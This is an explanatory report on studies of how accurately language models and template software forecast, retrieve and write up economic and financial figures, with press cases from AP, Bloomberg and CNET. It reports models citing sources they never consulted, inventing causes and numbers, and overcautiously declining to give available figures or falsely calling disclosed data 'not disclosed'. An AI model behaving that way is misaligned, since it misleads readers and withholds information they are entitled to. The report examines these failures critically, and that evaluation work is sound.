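Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026) compared simulated forecasts with real ones in *ChatMacro*. From May 13, 2024 to June 30, 2025, they asked GPT-4 Turbo every hour to forecast US inflation for the current month and the next twelve. The model had no internet access. They later used the same prompt with pretend dates from January 2019 to April 2024. Their benchmark was the Cleveland Fed's nowcast, an estimate of current-month inflation that the bank updates daily before the official figure comes out.

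The table compares the estimates for the current month. Typical errors are the square roots of the paper's mean squared errors, in percentage points.

| Months estimated | Typical error, GPT-4 Turbo | Typical error, Cleveland Fed | Wrong direction, GPT-4 Turbo | Wrong direction, Cleveland Fed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 to April 2023, simulated | 0.47 | 0.31 | 24% | 18% |
| May 2023 to April 2024, simulated | 0.48 | 0.13 | 67% | 8% |
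| May 2024 to June 2025, real time | 0.28 | 0.10 | 54% | 15% |

Alam and colleagues put the model's knowledge cutoff at April 2023, the end of the first period, although one OpenAI page gives December 2023. The model's mean squared error was 2.2 times the Cleveland Fed's before that date and 7.3 times in real time. In absolute terms, the model's real-time errors were smaller than its simulated ones, but inflation was also much steadier by then, and the Cleveland Fed's errors shrank more. The model got the direction of change wrong in 7 of 13 months, about as often as random guessing would.

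The test compared GPT-4 Turbo, which had no new data, with a bank that had plenty. The results therefore show the effect of missing data, but not how well the model would have reasoned from the same information as the bank.

The longer forecasts show the staleness most clearly. The twelve-month forecasts made in real time started from about the same level and followed nearly parallel paths, regardless of when the researchers requested them or how inflation had changed in the meantime. The prompt may have contributed, since it included "Jan2024: 3.2%" as an example of the format, and Alam and colleagues could not rule out that the model treated this figure as information.

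A reader of the replies would not have guessed that they were stale. In the first, from May 13, 2024, the model gave 2.9% for May and described its forecasts as "based on available economic data" up to that date and time. It made the forecasts look researched by listing BLS, the Federal Reserve, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank among its sources, although it could not consult any of them. Across the study, Alam and colleagues found no significant correlation between the sources the model cited and its forecasts.

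The simulated forecasts may have drawn on later data. When the researchers set the date to May 2021 and asked about inflation a year later, 17.5% of the answers were 8.6%, close to the actual May 2022 rate of 8.53%. Inflation had not exceeded 5% in the previous ten years, so a forecaster in 2021 would have had little reason to choose that number.

Alam and colleagues also added the top ten Bing search results to the prompt. The forecasts then varied more but did not reliably become more accurate.

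### One question about 1973

Chatbots with search can make mistakes even when the right page is easy to find. For the Market Research Society's *Inaccuracies of Generative AI based Search tools for extracting data* (2025), Jaan Nellis and Peter Furness asked a range of AI tools for the percentage change in UK GDP in each quarter of 1973. They chose 1973 because they expected only a few specialist websites to have figures that old. The table compares some of the answers, from June 4 and 5, 2025, with figures from the Office for National Statistics (ONS), which compiles the UK accounts.

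| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONS | 4.9% | 0.2% | −0.9% | −0.4% |
| Gemini | 4.9% | 0.2% | −0.9% | −0.4% |
| Copilot, first try | 5.3% | 0.5% | −0.7% | −0.1% |
| Copilot, second try | 4.9% | 0.2% | −0.9% | −0.4% |
| ChatGPT, first try | 5.0% | 0.1% | −0.9% | −0.4% |
| Perplexity | 1.7% | 2.2% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 without web access, first try | 0.5% | −0.4% | −0.7% | 0.6% |
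| Llama 3.1 without web access, fourth try | −0.7% | 0.5% | −1.9% | 2.8% |

ChatGPT's answer was out by only a tenth of a point in two quarters, and Nellis and Furness traced the difference to an old ONS page, which ChatGPT had copied correctly. The ONS had revised the figures some time after 2018 but left the earlier version online, at an address that differs from the current one only in its last few characters. Nellis told Research Live (*Generative AI models mostly inaccurate when sourcing statistical data, finds trial*) that old web pages like this were the main cause of errors in the experiment.

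Other failures had different causes. Google's search summary put first-quarter growth at 9.6%, directly above search results that listed the correct ONS page first. Claude found that page too, but its citation led to the annual figures, and it declined to answer. When Nellis and Furness asked ChatGPT again on a later day, it also declined and explained how to calculate the changes from the underlying data. Abstaining is better than inventing a figure, but in these cases the figure existed, so a reader would have missed sound information.

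Llama 3.1 had no web access and gave different figures on each of four tries, even though its earlier answers were still in the conversation. A small DeepSeek model, also offline, reasoned at length and concluded that it did not have the data. It then gave growth of 4%, 3%, 5% and −2% as a hypothetical example and advised the user to consult the ONS. The hedge was honest, but the example figures were an unnecessary risk because someone could easily copy them without the warning.

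The experiment used one deliberately hard question, repeated only a few times, so it is not a sound basis for ranking the tools. When Nellis and Furness checked again in September 2025, Google's chatbot and its search summary agreed. Copilot answered the same prompt wrongly and then correctly, and nothing in either reply would have shown the user which was correct. When repeated answers disagree, at least one is wrong, but matching answers may both come from the same outdated page.

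### Loading the right document

If old web pages cause many of the errors, giving the chatbot the correct publication might prevent them. Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues (2026) tested this in the IMF paper *StatGPT*. They asked ChatGPT for a table of growth rates for the G7 countries from 2018 to 2025, taken from the latest issue of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (the blog Conversable Economist reproduces the prompt).

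ChatGPT's accuracy was 34% when the prompt was entered ten times in one conversation, and 17% when it was entered in ten separate conversations. In five further attempts with the publication itself loaded, accuracy was 14%.

These percentages presumably refer to individual figures, of which each table should have contained 56 (seven countries and eight years). Percentages of whole tables would be multiples of 10% for ten tables and 20% for five. So ChatGPT probably got about a third of the numbers right, scattered among wrong ones that looked just like them, rather than about a third of the tables entirely right. The results also come from very few attempts, and figures in the same table tend to be right or wrong together, so the gap between 17% and 14% could easily be chance. It is safer to conclude that loading the document brought no visible benefit than that it did harm.

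One likely reason is the way such publications present their data. Data Stewards' *StatGPT and the Fourth Wave of Open Data*, a commentary on the IMF paper, points out that spreadsheets and static tables designed for human readers make it harder for an AI system to retrieve the official value. Without clear machine-readable labels, the system may choose the wrong series, unit or period. A person reading a printed table uses the headings, footnotes and layout to work out what each number means, but a model may receive the same page as a string of text in which a number is separated from its column heading.

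Figures are also harder to get right when the same publication reports similar measures. Tebrake (2025), in *Why the official statistics community needs StatGPT*, showed a chatbot's answer of 117.1 for a government debt figure. The October 2024 *World Economic Outlook* gave 123.256 for gross debt and 97.594 for net debt. The chatbot's answer matches neither, yet few readers would find it suspicious. Tebrake's "biggest fear" was that people would use such figures because they are easy to get and look plausible.

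Conversable Economist describes a short-term remedy from the IMF paper. The user starts with a broad question, narrows it to a particular dataset, and only then asks for particular figures. The exchange can establish which measure the user wants before the model gives any numbers.

### Letting the model write the query

The IMF's longer-term remedy is to have the model request figures from a statistical agency instead of producing them itself. In StatGPT, the system the paper is named after, a language model turns the user's question into a database query. If someone asks how fast Italy's economy grew in 2024, the model has to specify the dataset, the country, the measure (real GDP growth) and the year. The query goes to the agency's API, an interface through which programs request data, and the agency's system returns the published figure. According to the Market Research Society report,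 StatGPT writes its queries in SDMX, a standard format for statistical data, and then gives the result to a language model that answers the user.

This approach uses the model to translate a question into a database query, which language models do well, and takes the figures from the database. It removes most of the errors described above, because an API doesn't mix first estimates with later ones and can't supply a figure that the agency has not released. The query also leaves a record, so an editor can run it again and check whether the number is the same. Tebrake and colleagues say that users receive the exact published figure "every time".

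The model can still write the wrong query. Tebrake's slides list many possible meanings of "economic growth and inflation", including gross domestic product, gross domestic income, two versions of the consumer price index and several other price measures. They also list some twenty organisations that publish or redistribute such data. If a user asks about inflation and the model picks whichever measure is easiest to find, the database will return an accurate figure for a measure the user did not mean. The system should therefore show the name of the series and its reference period beside every figure. Since a language model writes the final answer, somebody should still compare the number in the text with the one the database returned.

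A database query normally returns the latest version of a series, which suits a report on current conditions. But explaining why markets reacted to a growth figure in April requires the figure investors saw then, so the database has to keep old versions and the query has to specify which one to return.

Coverage is the larger obstacle. In mid-2025, StatGPT drew mainly on international sources such as the IMF and World Bank, and Nellis and Furness noted that it had no connection to the two UK services they wanted it to use. Commercial firms now offer similar access, and in June 2026 Macrobond (2026) launched a feed that lets AI tools retrieve its economic data. Such access doesn't help where nobody has compiled a reliable series. For the small town with nine sales, a query might return the nine prices or their exact average, but the model would still have to tell the reader how little nine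 sales show about the market.

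## Tests that ask models to write or summarise financial reports

When a user supplies the data, a model doesn't need to recall any figures, but it still has to read them correctly, choose which ones to mention, and avoid adding causes that the data don't show. Researchers have tested this by giving models share prices, company accounts and housing data and checking what they wrote.

### Reports from a column of prices

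The test closest to everyday market commentary comes from the bank J.P. Morgan. In *AI Analyst*, Fons, Kochkina and colleagues (2025) gave five models daily closing prices from 2019 to 2024 for the S&P 500, the Nasdaq, the Dow Jones and Japan's Nikkei 225. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Google's Gemini, Meta's Llama 3.2 and Microsoft's Phi-3. Each prompt asked for a short report covering one year. Some prompts included only the prices, while others added technical indicators (statistics calculated from past prices, such as a 50-day moving average).

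The short prompt named the index and asked about trends, volatility and price patterns. It contained no news and did not ask for causes, but the models often gave them. One report on the S&P 500 correctly described a fall of about a third to 2,237.4 on March 23, 2020. It then described the recovery as "seemingly buoyed by a mix of fiscal stimulus, accommodative monetary policy" and optimism about the economy. That is a reasonable account of 2020, but the prices don't show it, so the model must have got it from its training.

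To separate such additions from the data, Fons and colleagues had GPT-4o divide the reports into segments and sort them into three categories:

- **Direct reference:** the segment cites the data, as with the low on March 23.
- **Financial interpretation:** the segment draws a conclusion from the data alone, for example that the market was volatile.
- **External knowledge:** the segment uses information from outside the data, such as the stimulus.

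Most unsupported causes would count as external knowledge. In short reports on the real indexes, that category made up 11% of GPT-4o's segments, 10% of GPT-4o-mini's, 8% of Llama's and 7% of Gemini's.

The team also generated two artificial price series from a random process, one dated 2019 to 2024 and the other 2024 to 2029, which ran past the end of the models' training data. No event caused any of these price moves, so any cause a model named would be invented. In GPT-4o's short reports on the artificial series, the external share was 5%.

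### How reliable the sorting is

These percentages depend on how well GPT-4o sorted the segments, and it was poor at recognising external knowledge. An expert checked 787 segments from 52 reports. For each label in the table below, precision is the share of segments given that label that were labelled correctly, and recall is the share of segments needing that label that received it.

| Correct category | Segments | Precision | Recall |
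|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reference | 457 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Financial interpretation | 293 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| External knowledge | 37 | 0.30 | 0.46 |

These values come from the paper's counts of how GPT-4o classified each kind of segment. The paper's results table appears to swap the last two rows, which makes GPT-4o look good at identifying external knowledge. Overall accuracy was 80%, but always answering "direct reference" would have scored 58%. GPT-4o labelled 57 segments as external knowledge and was right about 17 of them. It missed 20 of the 37 segments that did contain external knowledge.

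It also gave that label to 40 of the other 750 segments, or 5.3%. Reports with no external knowledge would therefore appear to contain about 5%. That is the share found in GPT-4o's short reports on artificial prices, so GPT-4o may have added almost no outside events to them. The share for real indexes was 11%, well above that level, so those reports probably did include some outside events. The correction is rough because the check included only 37 examples of external knowledge.

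### More hedging near the cutoff

Fons and colleagues counted hedging words such as "might", "likely" and "potentially". In reports on the real indexes, GPT-4o used more of them as the data approached and passed its knowledge cutoff. Llama 3.2 partly followed this pattern and Gemini did not. None of the models showed a clear trend on the artificial series. The external share of GPT-4o's segments fell as its hedging increased.

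The supplied prices were as complete for 2024 as for 2020, so weaker data cannot explain GPT-4o's extra hedges. They probably reflect what the model had learned in training. It knew less about recent events and mentioned fewer of them, which would justify more caution about causes but not about closing prices. A simple word count doesn't show which statements the model hedged, and it can miss some hedges. The team's list includes "seem" but not "seemingly", the word that hedged the causes in the S&P 500 example.

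Mentions of outside events may also have fallen because the later years had no event as obvious as the start of the pandemic, which almost any writer would mention in a report on 2020. Even a model with full knowledge of 2024 might have mentioned fewer events for that year.

The test also did not vary the amount of data, so it can't show whether a model hedges more with nine house sales than with a year of daily prices.

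### Months that were not in the data

The experts who read the reports found that some cited a 200-day moving average, although the prompt supplied only 50-day averages, and others mentioned months that the data did not cover. One report described a peak in mid-December 2023 followed by a decline in late September and early October of the same year. Reports also tended to dwell on rises and avoid low points, but Fons and colleagues did not measure how strong this tendency was.

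These problems were hard to spot from the writing alone. The experts rated GPT-4o's short S&P 500 reports at 5.0 out of 5 for fluency but 3.83 for consistency with the data. An automated judge, also based on GPT-4o, found that the consistency of both GPT models' short reports declined after their cutoff, even though the prompt contained all the prices they needed. That result is less certain because the judge's consistency scores had a correlation of only 0.33 with the experts'.

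*Systematic Multi-Aspect Evaluation of Time Series-Based Report Generation* (Fons, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the research, concludes that larger models write high-quality reports but still need human oversight, partly because they can get the order of events wrong. Software can catch many such mistakes by checking every date and indicator in the text against the input.

### Working out figures from tables

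Company accounts are harder to read than a column of prices, since one filing may contain twenty tables with different units and periods. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) removed figures from the text of annual reports and asked models to work them out from the tables and nearby sentences. The main test covered 2,406 figures from 453 large American companies. Claude Sonnet 4 recovered 95.6% of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro 91.9%, GPT-4.1 89.2% and Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, 37.0%.

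Many of Llama's mistakes were errors of scale, such as writing "$150" for "$150 million". Correcting these alone would have raised its accuracy to 57.7%. A program can easily check for this kind of error if the table states its units.

Other mistakes are harder to notice. One passage said that a fund had bought a 90% interest in a venture, which then paid $62.1 million for a shopping centre. The hidden figure was the price of the fund's interest. GPT-4.1 and Claude took 90% of $62.1 million and answered $55.9 million. But the venture had borrowed part of the money. A table elsewhere gave an 18.1% share of the mortgage as $7.2 million, which implies total debt of about $39.7 million. Subtracting the debt leaves $22.4 million of equity, 90% of which is $20.2 million. Only Gemini gave this correct answer. The wrong answer used real figures and correct arithmetic, so an editor who checked only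 the arithmetic would have approved it.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that accuracy falls as calculations become more complex. Their evidence for the hardest calculations is thin because the main test included only ten such figures. Gemini's 90% means it made one mistake, and Claude's 80% means it made two. In the larger groups, Claude scored 97.0% when it only had to copy a cell and 82.6% when it had to compare periods or categories, the kind of calculation behind "up 6% on the year", but Gemini did slightly better on comparisons than on copying.

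The test also provides little evidence about abstention, because it left out figures that the supplied material could not establish. In a sample that experts checked, 824 of 1,124 figures were of this kind. Zhang and colleagues kept a figure in the main test only if GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all judged it answerable, and then tested the same three models on it. This probably removed some of the hardest cases. It also removed the cases that matter most when data are thin, where a model should say that the table doesn't contain the answer.

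### When the model finds its own inputs

Models make other errors when they have to collect the data themselves. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk, 2026), a working paper published by Spain's securities regulator, the CNMV, tested ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity on the 35 companies in Spain's main share index. Each month from April 2025 to January 2026, the chatbots scored how likely each share was to beat the index over the next month. The tests used whichever version of each chatbot was available at the time.

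Several of the failures they recorded involved missing or outdated inputs:

| What the chatbot needed | What it used |
|---|---|
| A closing price | 18.40, which appeared in none of the available data |
| Share price and earnings from matching periods | A 2024 share price with 2025 earnings |
| Accounts of the Spanish travel technology firm Amadeus | Accounts of Amadeus Fire, a different company |
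| A ratio of price to earnings | 22, inferred from text calling the firm "overvalued" |
| Earnings that were missing | Zero |
| Separate scores for each bank | 0.85 for all of them |

In the example of the "overvalued" firm, the chatbot turned a vague opinion into a precise number, and a reader would have had no reason to suspect that no one had calculated it. In another case, a chatbot lowered a score from 0.58 to 0.55 to reflect "uncertainty" but gave no method for the adjustment. This looks like a hedge, but readers cannot tell from it what is uncertain or by how much.

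Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk don't report error rates because, they say, these depend too heavily on the prompt and the model. Their examples therefore show what can go wrong but not how often. They saw clear improvement over the ten months, including fewer invented figures and better handling of missing values, but all the main types of failure still occurred in January 2026.

They recommend that a model show its calculations and cite a source and date for every input. Someone should then open the sources, because a model can invent a citation or misread a genuine page. Asking the model to correct itself is not enough. In one case, a chatbot admitted that its figure for a company's return on equity was wrong and gave the right one, but kept using the wrong one in its calculation.

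Human corrections had a less certain effect on the predictions. Portfolios based on the chatbots' scores beat the index by an average of 2.2% a month when the chatbots followed a detailed prompt, and by 3.0% when people also reviewed the work. But with human review, the share of companies correctly predicted to beat or trail the index fell from 57.9% to 57.1%. The test also covered only ten months, which is a short time to judge an investment strategy.

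More recent work suggests that finding data is still a weak point. *FinDeepIndicator* (2026) tested whether models with search could build financial indicators from start to finish. It found that data collection was the main bottleneck and that economy-wide indicators gave the models the most trouble. *FinanceHarness* (Xiao, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested financial research more broadly and restricted models to information available at the time. Even a system using Opus 5 scored below 45%. Some marking criteria were based on later events, so a low score may reflect poor forecasts as well as poor research.

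### Caveats that summaries leave out

A summary can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, using filings and earnings calls from the 100 largest US companies in the first three quarters of fiscal 2025. GPT-5.4-mini reduced each document to 20 bullet points, about 4% of its original length. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, then read either the full text or the summary and judged whether it implied that the share price would fall by more than 5% over the next quarter ("bear"), rise by more than 5% ("bull"), or end up in between ("neutral").

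Gemini sometimes gave a different answer when given the same full text again. The table shows how often its answer differed from its first answer on the full text.

| What Gemini read | Filings | Earnings calls |
|---|---|---|
| The full text again | 11.0% | 8.8% |
| A summary from an ordinary prompt | 33.0% | 23.9% |
| A summary from a prompt that asked for context | 21.3% | 22.2% |
| One of two such summaries, chosen after checks against the source | 20.3% | 18.5% |

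An ordinary summary changed the decision about three times as often as rereading did. Results were similar when Claude Haiku 4.5 made the decisions. Averaged over the two models, summaries changed 31.5% of decisions on filings and 24.9% on earnings calls, while rereading changed 7.0% and 5.7%.

Missing caveats seem to explain part of this. Lee and colleagues split the filings into individual facts and marked those that put a headline result in context, such as a comparison, an offsetting cost or a warning. These made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% of those in the summaries. The researchers then added some omitted facts back to the summaries that had changed Gemini's call. Adding context restored the original call in 37% of cases, while adding boilerplate or random facts from the same filing restored it in 16% to 19%. This suggests that extra length alone explains only part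 of the recovery.

An earnings call by the defence company Lockheed Martin shows how this happens. Managers described the Golden Dome missile-defence programme as an opportunity they could not yet quantify, and warned that they could not rule out further problems on older programmes. GPT-5.4-mini's summary called munitions and Golden Dome "the main new upside" and left out the warning. A summary by the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Flash kept both qualifications. Gemini's judgement was neutral when it read the full text or DeepSeek's summary, but bullish when it read GPT's.

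The remedy in the table's third row is only a change of prompt, with instructions to keep the comparison that gives a number meaning and to include a caveat when it materially changes the interpretation. For filings, this lowered the share of changed calls by about 12 percentage points. For earnings calls, the improvement was small enough to be chance, perhaps because the ordinary summaries had already kept most of the context. Even summaries with 40 bullets changed calls far more often than rereading did.

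The reader in this experiment was a model, and its first call may have been wrong. A changed call therefore shows that the summary conveyed something different, but doesn't show that it led to a worse decision. Lee and colleagues used a commercial share-forecasting product, which offers some evidence on whether summaries worsen decisions. When the product used ordinary summaries instead of the full documents, the correlation between its predictions and actual returns was about an eighth lower. They reported relative changes but withheld the correlations themselves, so the absolute loss may have been tiny.

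### A low error rate still spoils many reports

Developers have since replaced many of the models in these tests, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and GPT-4.1. *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (Luo, Gong and colleagues, November 2026) reports a test of newer models. Four models wrote 1,440 investment memos on 30 large companies over 12 quarters, using only official filings and related company documents. An automated checker then compared 77,272 claims with the same documents.

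| | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Qwen3.8-flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims the documents contradict | 1.8% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Memos with at least one such claim | 37% | 41% | 40% | 41% |
| Memos expected to have one if errors were independent | 68% | 47% | 43% | 47% |
| False statements that a figure was "not disclosed" | 132 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Each memo contained about 50 to 60 claims, so an error rate below 2% still left at least one contradicted claim in roughly four memos out of ten. The third row applies the formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the error rate and n is the average number of claims in a memo. GPT-5.5's actual share of memos with a contradicted claim is far below the formula's result because its errors were concentrated in fewer memos. Its faulty memos contained three contradicted claims on average, compared with about 1.5 for the other models.

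A third of GPT-5.5's contradicted claims were false statements that a company had not disclosed a figure. The prompt had told every model to write "not disclosed" when information was unavailable, rather than infer it. That is a sensible way to avoid invented numbers, but GPT-5.5 sometimes applied it to figures that were in the documents. In a memo on Home Depot, it listed comparable sales growth as "not disclosed" in three places, although the earnings release gave a rise of 0.8%. A test that counts only invented figures would not detect this form of over-hedging.

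The same memo put Home Depot's quarterly sales at $39.7 billion, then gave sales of $52.8 billion for building materials alone. The second figure was presumably for the full year, since it exceeds the company's total for the quarter. *FinVerify* (2026) describes a related error as "right number, wrong account", in which a figure matches a source but belongs to another company, period or unit. A checker that only looks for the number somewhere in the filing would accept such a figure.

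The true error rates could be higher than the table shows. People reviewed 200 of the claims that the checker had marked as contradicted and agreed with 94% of those labels. But the paper still has blank placeholders where the results of a similar review of claims marked correct should be, so readers can't tell how many errors the checker missed. Luo and colleagues also warn that the checker often labelled claims about events after the quarter as unverified instead of wrong, so a memo could present later information as if it had been known at the time, and this would not be counted as an error.

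### A test on housing data

Kim and Hwang (2026), in *From Forecasts to Auditable Reports*, tested models on a property problem with sparse data. Under South Korea's *jeonse* system, a tenant pays the landlord a large deposit instead of most or all of the rent and gets it back at the end of the lease. A public body guarantees repayment and wants early warning of defaults. Defaults are rare in most places, so more than half of the monthly default rates in the forecasting test were zero.

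A separate statistical model made the forecasts, and eight language models wrote reports on them for 24 artificial cases based on the real data. One version of the task gave the models raw data. Another added an "evidence card", on which ordinary software had already fixed the forecast, the recent average, the direction of change, the main drivers and any caveats, including the number of observed defaults and a warning when the sample was small. A third version also specified the order in which to present the evidence. The table shows the share of full reports that passed each check.

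| | Raw data | Evidence card | Card and set order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the figures behind the direction of change | 70.8% | 87.5% | 100.0% |
| Mentioned the key period | 21.9% | 62.0% | 90.6% |
| Kept the main driver | 90.6% | 98.4% | 100.0% |
| Used the high-risk comparison correctly | 77.1% | 86.5% | 91.7% |

When given raw data, some models reversed the direction of change, altered units, or confused the current case with a historical one. On a wider set of questions, the card raised the average quality score from 5.8 to 6.7 out of 10. It helped the weakest models most, while GPT-4o's score rose only from 8.56 to 8.77.

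Part of the gain comes from how Kim and Hwang measured success. The card specified which period and driver to mention, and the checks then tested whether the models had mentioned them. A model with only raw data might have chosen another period that was just as relevant. The improvement in the direction figures is more convincing, because the correct values don't depend on anyone's choice of emphasis.

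The most useful part of the design for thin data is that software determines when a small-sample warning is needed, so the language model doesn't have to detect the problem. A similar card for the small town with nine sales could contain the 6% rise, the interval from −20% to +41%, and a statement that the sales don't show whether prices rose or fell. None of the four checks in the table shows whether models kept such warnings in their reports.

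Kim and Hwang also showed a sample report to 51 analysts and other practitioners. Most found it helpful, and 90% agreed that they could check its contents. Only 63% agreed that it helped them detect errors or overstatements.

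## Errors found in published automated financial writing

Errors in published commentary come to light only if a reader, a competitor or the publisher notices them, whereas researchers who test a model know the right answers in advance. The known cases are therefore a poor guide to how often automated writing contains errors, but they show how an error starts and how it gets past an editor. The clearest case dates from 2015, before newsrooms used today's language models.

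### Netflix and the missing split

In July 2014 the Associated Press (AP) began producing company earnings stories with Wordsmith, a template program from Automated Insights. People write the phrases and the rules for choosing between them in advance, and the program fills in the numbers. According to Nieman Reports' *Automation in the Newsroom*, the numbers for AP's stories came from Zacks Investment Research, whose analysts built a feed for AP from company filings, press releases and share prices.

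Netflix published its second-quarter results on July 15, 2015. AP's automated story stated that "Netflix shares have decreased 71% since the beginning of the year", when they had actually more than doubled. Business Insider's *Humans* quotes the sentence.

July 15 was also the first day of trading after a seven-for-one split. Netflix had given shareholders six extra shares for each one they held, so each share was worth about a seventh as much. The price went from around $700 on Tuesday to about $98 on Wednesday, but nobody lost any money. To measure a change across a split like this, a writer must divide the earlier prices by seven. The data Wordsmith received did not reflect the split.

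A 71% fall to $98 implies a January price of about $338. Divided by seven, that is about $48, and a move from $48 to $98 is a rise of 103%. In general, if a share's true growth is g and the company splits each share into k, an unadjusted series shows a change of

(1 + g)/k − 1,

which here is 2.03/7 − 1, or −71%.

The same fault caused a second error. Splinter's *Did a robot reporter screw up the AP's Netflix earnings story?* explained that AP compared earnings of 6 cents a share with a forecast of 32 cents, under a headline saying Netflix had missed forecasts. The earnings were per new share, but the forecast was per old share.

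| | As AP published it | With every figure per new share |
|---|---|---|
| Price in January | about $338 (implied) | about $48 |
| Price on July 15 | about $98 | about $98 |
| Change since January | −71% | +103% |
| Forecast earnings per share | 32 cents | about 4.6 cents |
| Actual earnings per share | 6 cents | 6 cents |
| Result | Missed the forecast | Beat the forecast |

An alarm for extreme values would have caught the 71% fall, but Wordsmith had none. Such an alarm misses errors that produce plausible figures. If Netflix had split its shares two for one, the same fault would have turned the 103% rise into a rise of about 1.5%, which looks ordinary.

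Netflix had announced the split on June 23, three weeks earlier, and had named the first day of trading at the new price (Netflix, 2015). As a better check, software could have compared each company with a list of recent splits, then held any matching story until somebody confirmed that every price and forecast used the same share count.

People also made mistakes about Netflix that day. AP's reporter wrote that the split had happened the previous week, and AP had to issue the correction that appears at the top of Liedtke's *Correction*. Business Insider wrote that the unadjusted price seemed to drop "almost 80%" overnight, but a fall from $700 to $98 is 86%.

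AP corrected the automated story, but other outlets had already published it, and Nieman Reports found that uncorrected copies stayed online. A language model that searches the web could still retrieve one.

### What AP's error rate counted

Six months before the Netflix story, AP's assistant business editor, Philana Patterson, said that automation had brought "far fewer errors" than writing earnings reports by hand (interviewed by White, in *Automated earnings stories multiply*). Automated Insights made the same claim in a press release, which Poynter (2015) reprinted. Columbia Journalism Review's *Guide to Automated Journalism* (2016) cites Lou Ferrara, a former AP vice president, as saying that the error rate had fallen from about 7% to about 1%, mostly because the software avoided typos and transposed digits.

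Ferrara's figures lack a definition of an error and the number of stories checked, and Patterson declined to give Nieman Reports exact figures. In *How computers are now writing business news stories* (Armstrong, 2016), AP's business editor, Lisa Gibbs, described "a bit of an audit" of small errors but gave no results.

AP may have published more earnings stories with errors after automation, even though each story was less likely to contain one. Its staff had written about 300 earnings stories a quarter, and the software produced more than 3,000. A 7% error rate means 21 stories with errors out of 300, while a 1% rate means 30 out of 3,000.

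Many of the extra stories covered small companies that few people follow. Outsiders noticed the Netflix error the same day, but a wrong figure for a small manufacturer might go unreported. If AP counted only reported errors, its error rate could have fallen partly for that reason. AP also chose to leave more analytical material, such as the main factors behind a trend, out of the automated stories, which removed a possible source of errors.

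*Guide to Automated Journalism* mentions a web search that listed thousands of corrected automated stories, most with minor errors such as the wrong company location. The search doesn't disprove Ferrara's 1% error rate, because it can list every outlet's copy of the same story. AP had published perhaps 20,000 automated stories by then, so a 1% error rate would mean about 200 stories with errors, far fewer than the search listed.

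A simple error rate gives a misspelled name the same weight as a report that a share has collapsed when it has doubled. Software may well transpose fewer digits than a reporter on deadline, but for a reader deciding whether to sell, removing several typos would not make up for one false report of that kind.

In July 2026, the Associated Press (2026) reported in an automated story on Netflix that revenue of $12.56 billion "did not meet Street forecasts" of $12.57 billion. The statement is correct, but the shortfall was less than a tenth of one percent, and a human writer might have called the result in line with forecasts.

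### Bloomberg's corrected summaries

In January 2025, Bloomberg News began putting AI-written summaries at the top of its articles. By late March it had corrected at least three dozen of them, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in *Bloomberg has a rocky start with AI summaries* (Roush, 2025).

A Bloomberg article correctly reported that President Trump would announce car tariffs as soon as that day, but its automated summary gave the wrong timing for a broader set of tariffs. The Washington Times (2025) did its own search and found at least 20 articles whose summaries Bloomberg had removed. Bloomberg took down one summary because it lacked attribution for when tariffs were due to start. Another wrongly stated that the United Steelworkers union opposed a mill owner's plans.

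Tariff news is full of dates because governments announce a tariff on one day and apply it on another, often while planning a larger one. A model that shortens a tariff article can easily attach a date to the wrong event. A subtler error is dropping an attribution, which can make one person's expectation look like a fact.

Bloomberg replied that it publishes thousands of articles a day and that "currently 99 percent of A.I. summaries meet our editorial standards" (quoted by Siegler, in *An AI Solution in Search of a Problem, Creates a Problem*). It added that journalists can remove a summary before or after publication.

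Neither number gives an error rate. If Bloomberg published 45 summaries a day for 80 days, three dozen corrections would be 1% of the total. If it published 1,000 a day, the corrections would be 0.045%, and a 1% failure rate would mean 800 substandard summaries, of which readers would know about only 36. Journalists might have removed the others before publication, or nobody might have noticed them. To tell these possibilities apart, an outsider would need to know how many summaries Bloomberg published, how many somebody checked, and whether its standards cover style as well as accuracy.

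The tariff error also shows how language models differ from template software. In the Netflix story, Wordsmith repeated a fault in its input. One such fault can quickly produce many wrong stories, as the Tow Center's *For News Organizations* warns, but an editor can prevent the error in later stories by fixing the feed or the template. In the tariff case, Bloomberg's article was right and the model introduced the mistake when summarising it. Checking the input would have caught the Netflix error, but catching the tariff error required comparing the summary with the article.

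A language model can also repeat bad inputs, and it can add claims that the inputs never contained. Given the unadjusted Netflix prices, it might have flagged the 71% fall as inconsistent with other information about the company, or it might have invented an explanation, such as competition or weak subscriber growth. Invented explanations are a real risk, since models in the J.P. Morgan tests added causes when given only columns of prices. AP's template reported the false fall but did not invent a reason for it.

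### CNET checked every article

Unlike AP or Bloomberg, the technology site CNET published both the number of articles and the number it corrected. Starting in November 2022, it used an in-house AI engine to help write 77 short personal finance explainers, about 1% of its content according to MediaPost's *AI Copy Stands Corrected*. After outsiders found errors in one of them, CNET audited them all and corrected 41, or 53% (Engadget's *CNET had to correct most of its AI-written articles*).

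The article that prompted the audit explained compound interest. *CNET's Article-Writing AI Is Already Publishing Very Dumb Errors* (Futurism, 2023) pointed out that the article said savers would "earn" $10,300 in a year on a deposit of $10,000 at 3%. That figure is the total balance, of which only $300 is interest. The article also said that a one-year certificate of deposit compounds only once, although some banks compound theirs daily or monthly.

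The article's mistake about loans would have misled borrowers more. It described a $25,000 car loan at 4% as costing "a flat $1,000 in interest per year", but borrowers pay interest only on what they still owe. On a five-year loan with monthly payments, the interest is about $916 in the first year and $118 in the last. The total is about $2,600, roughly half the $5,000 that the article's method gives.

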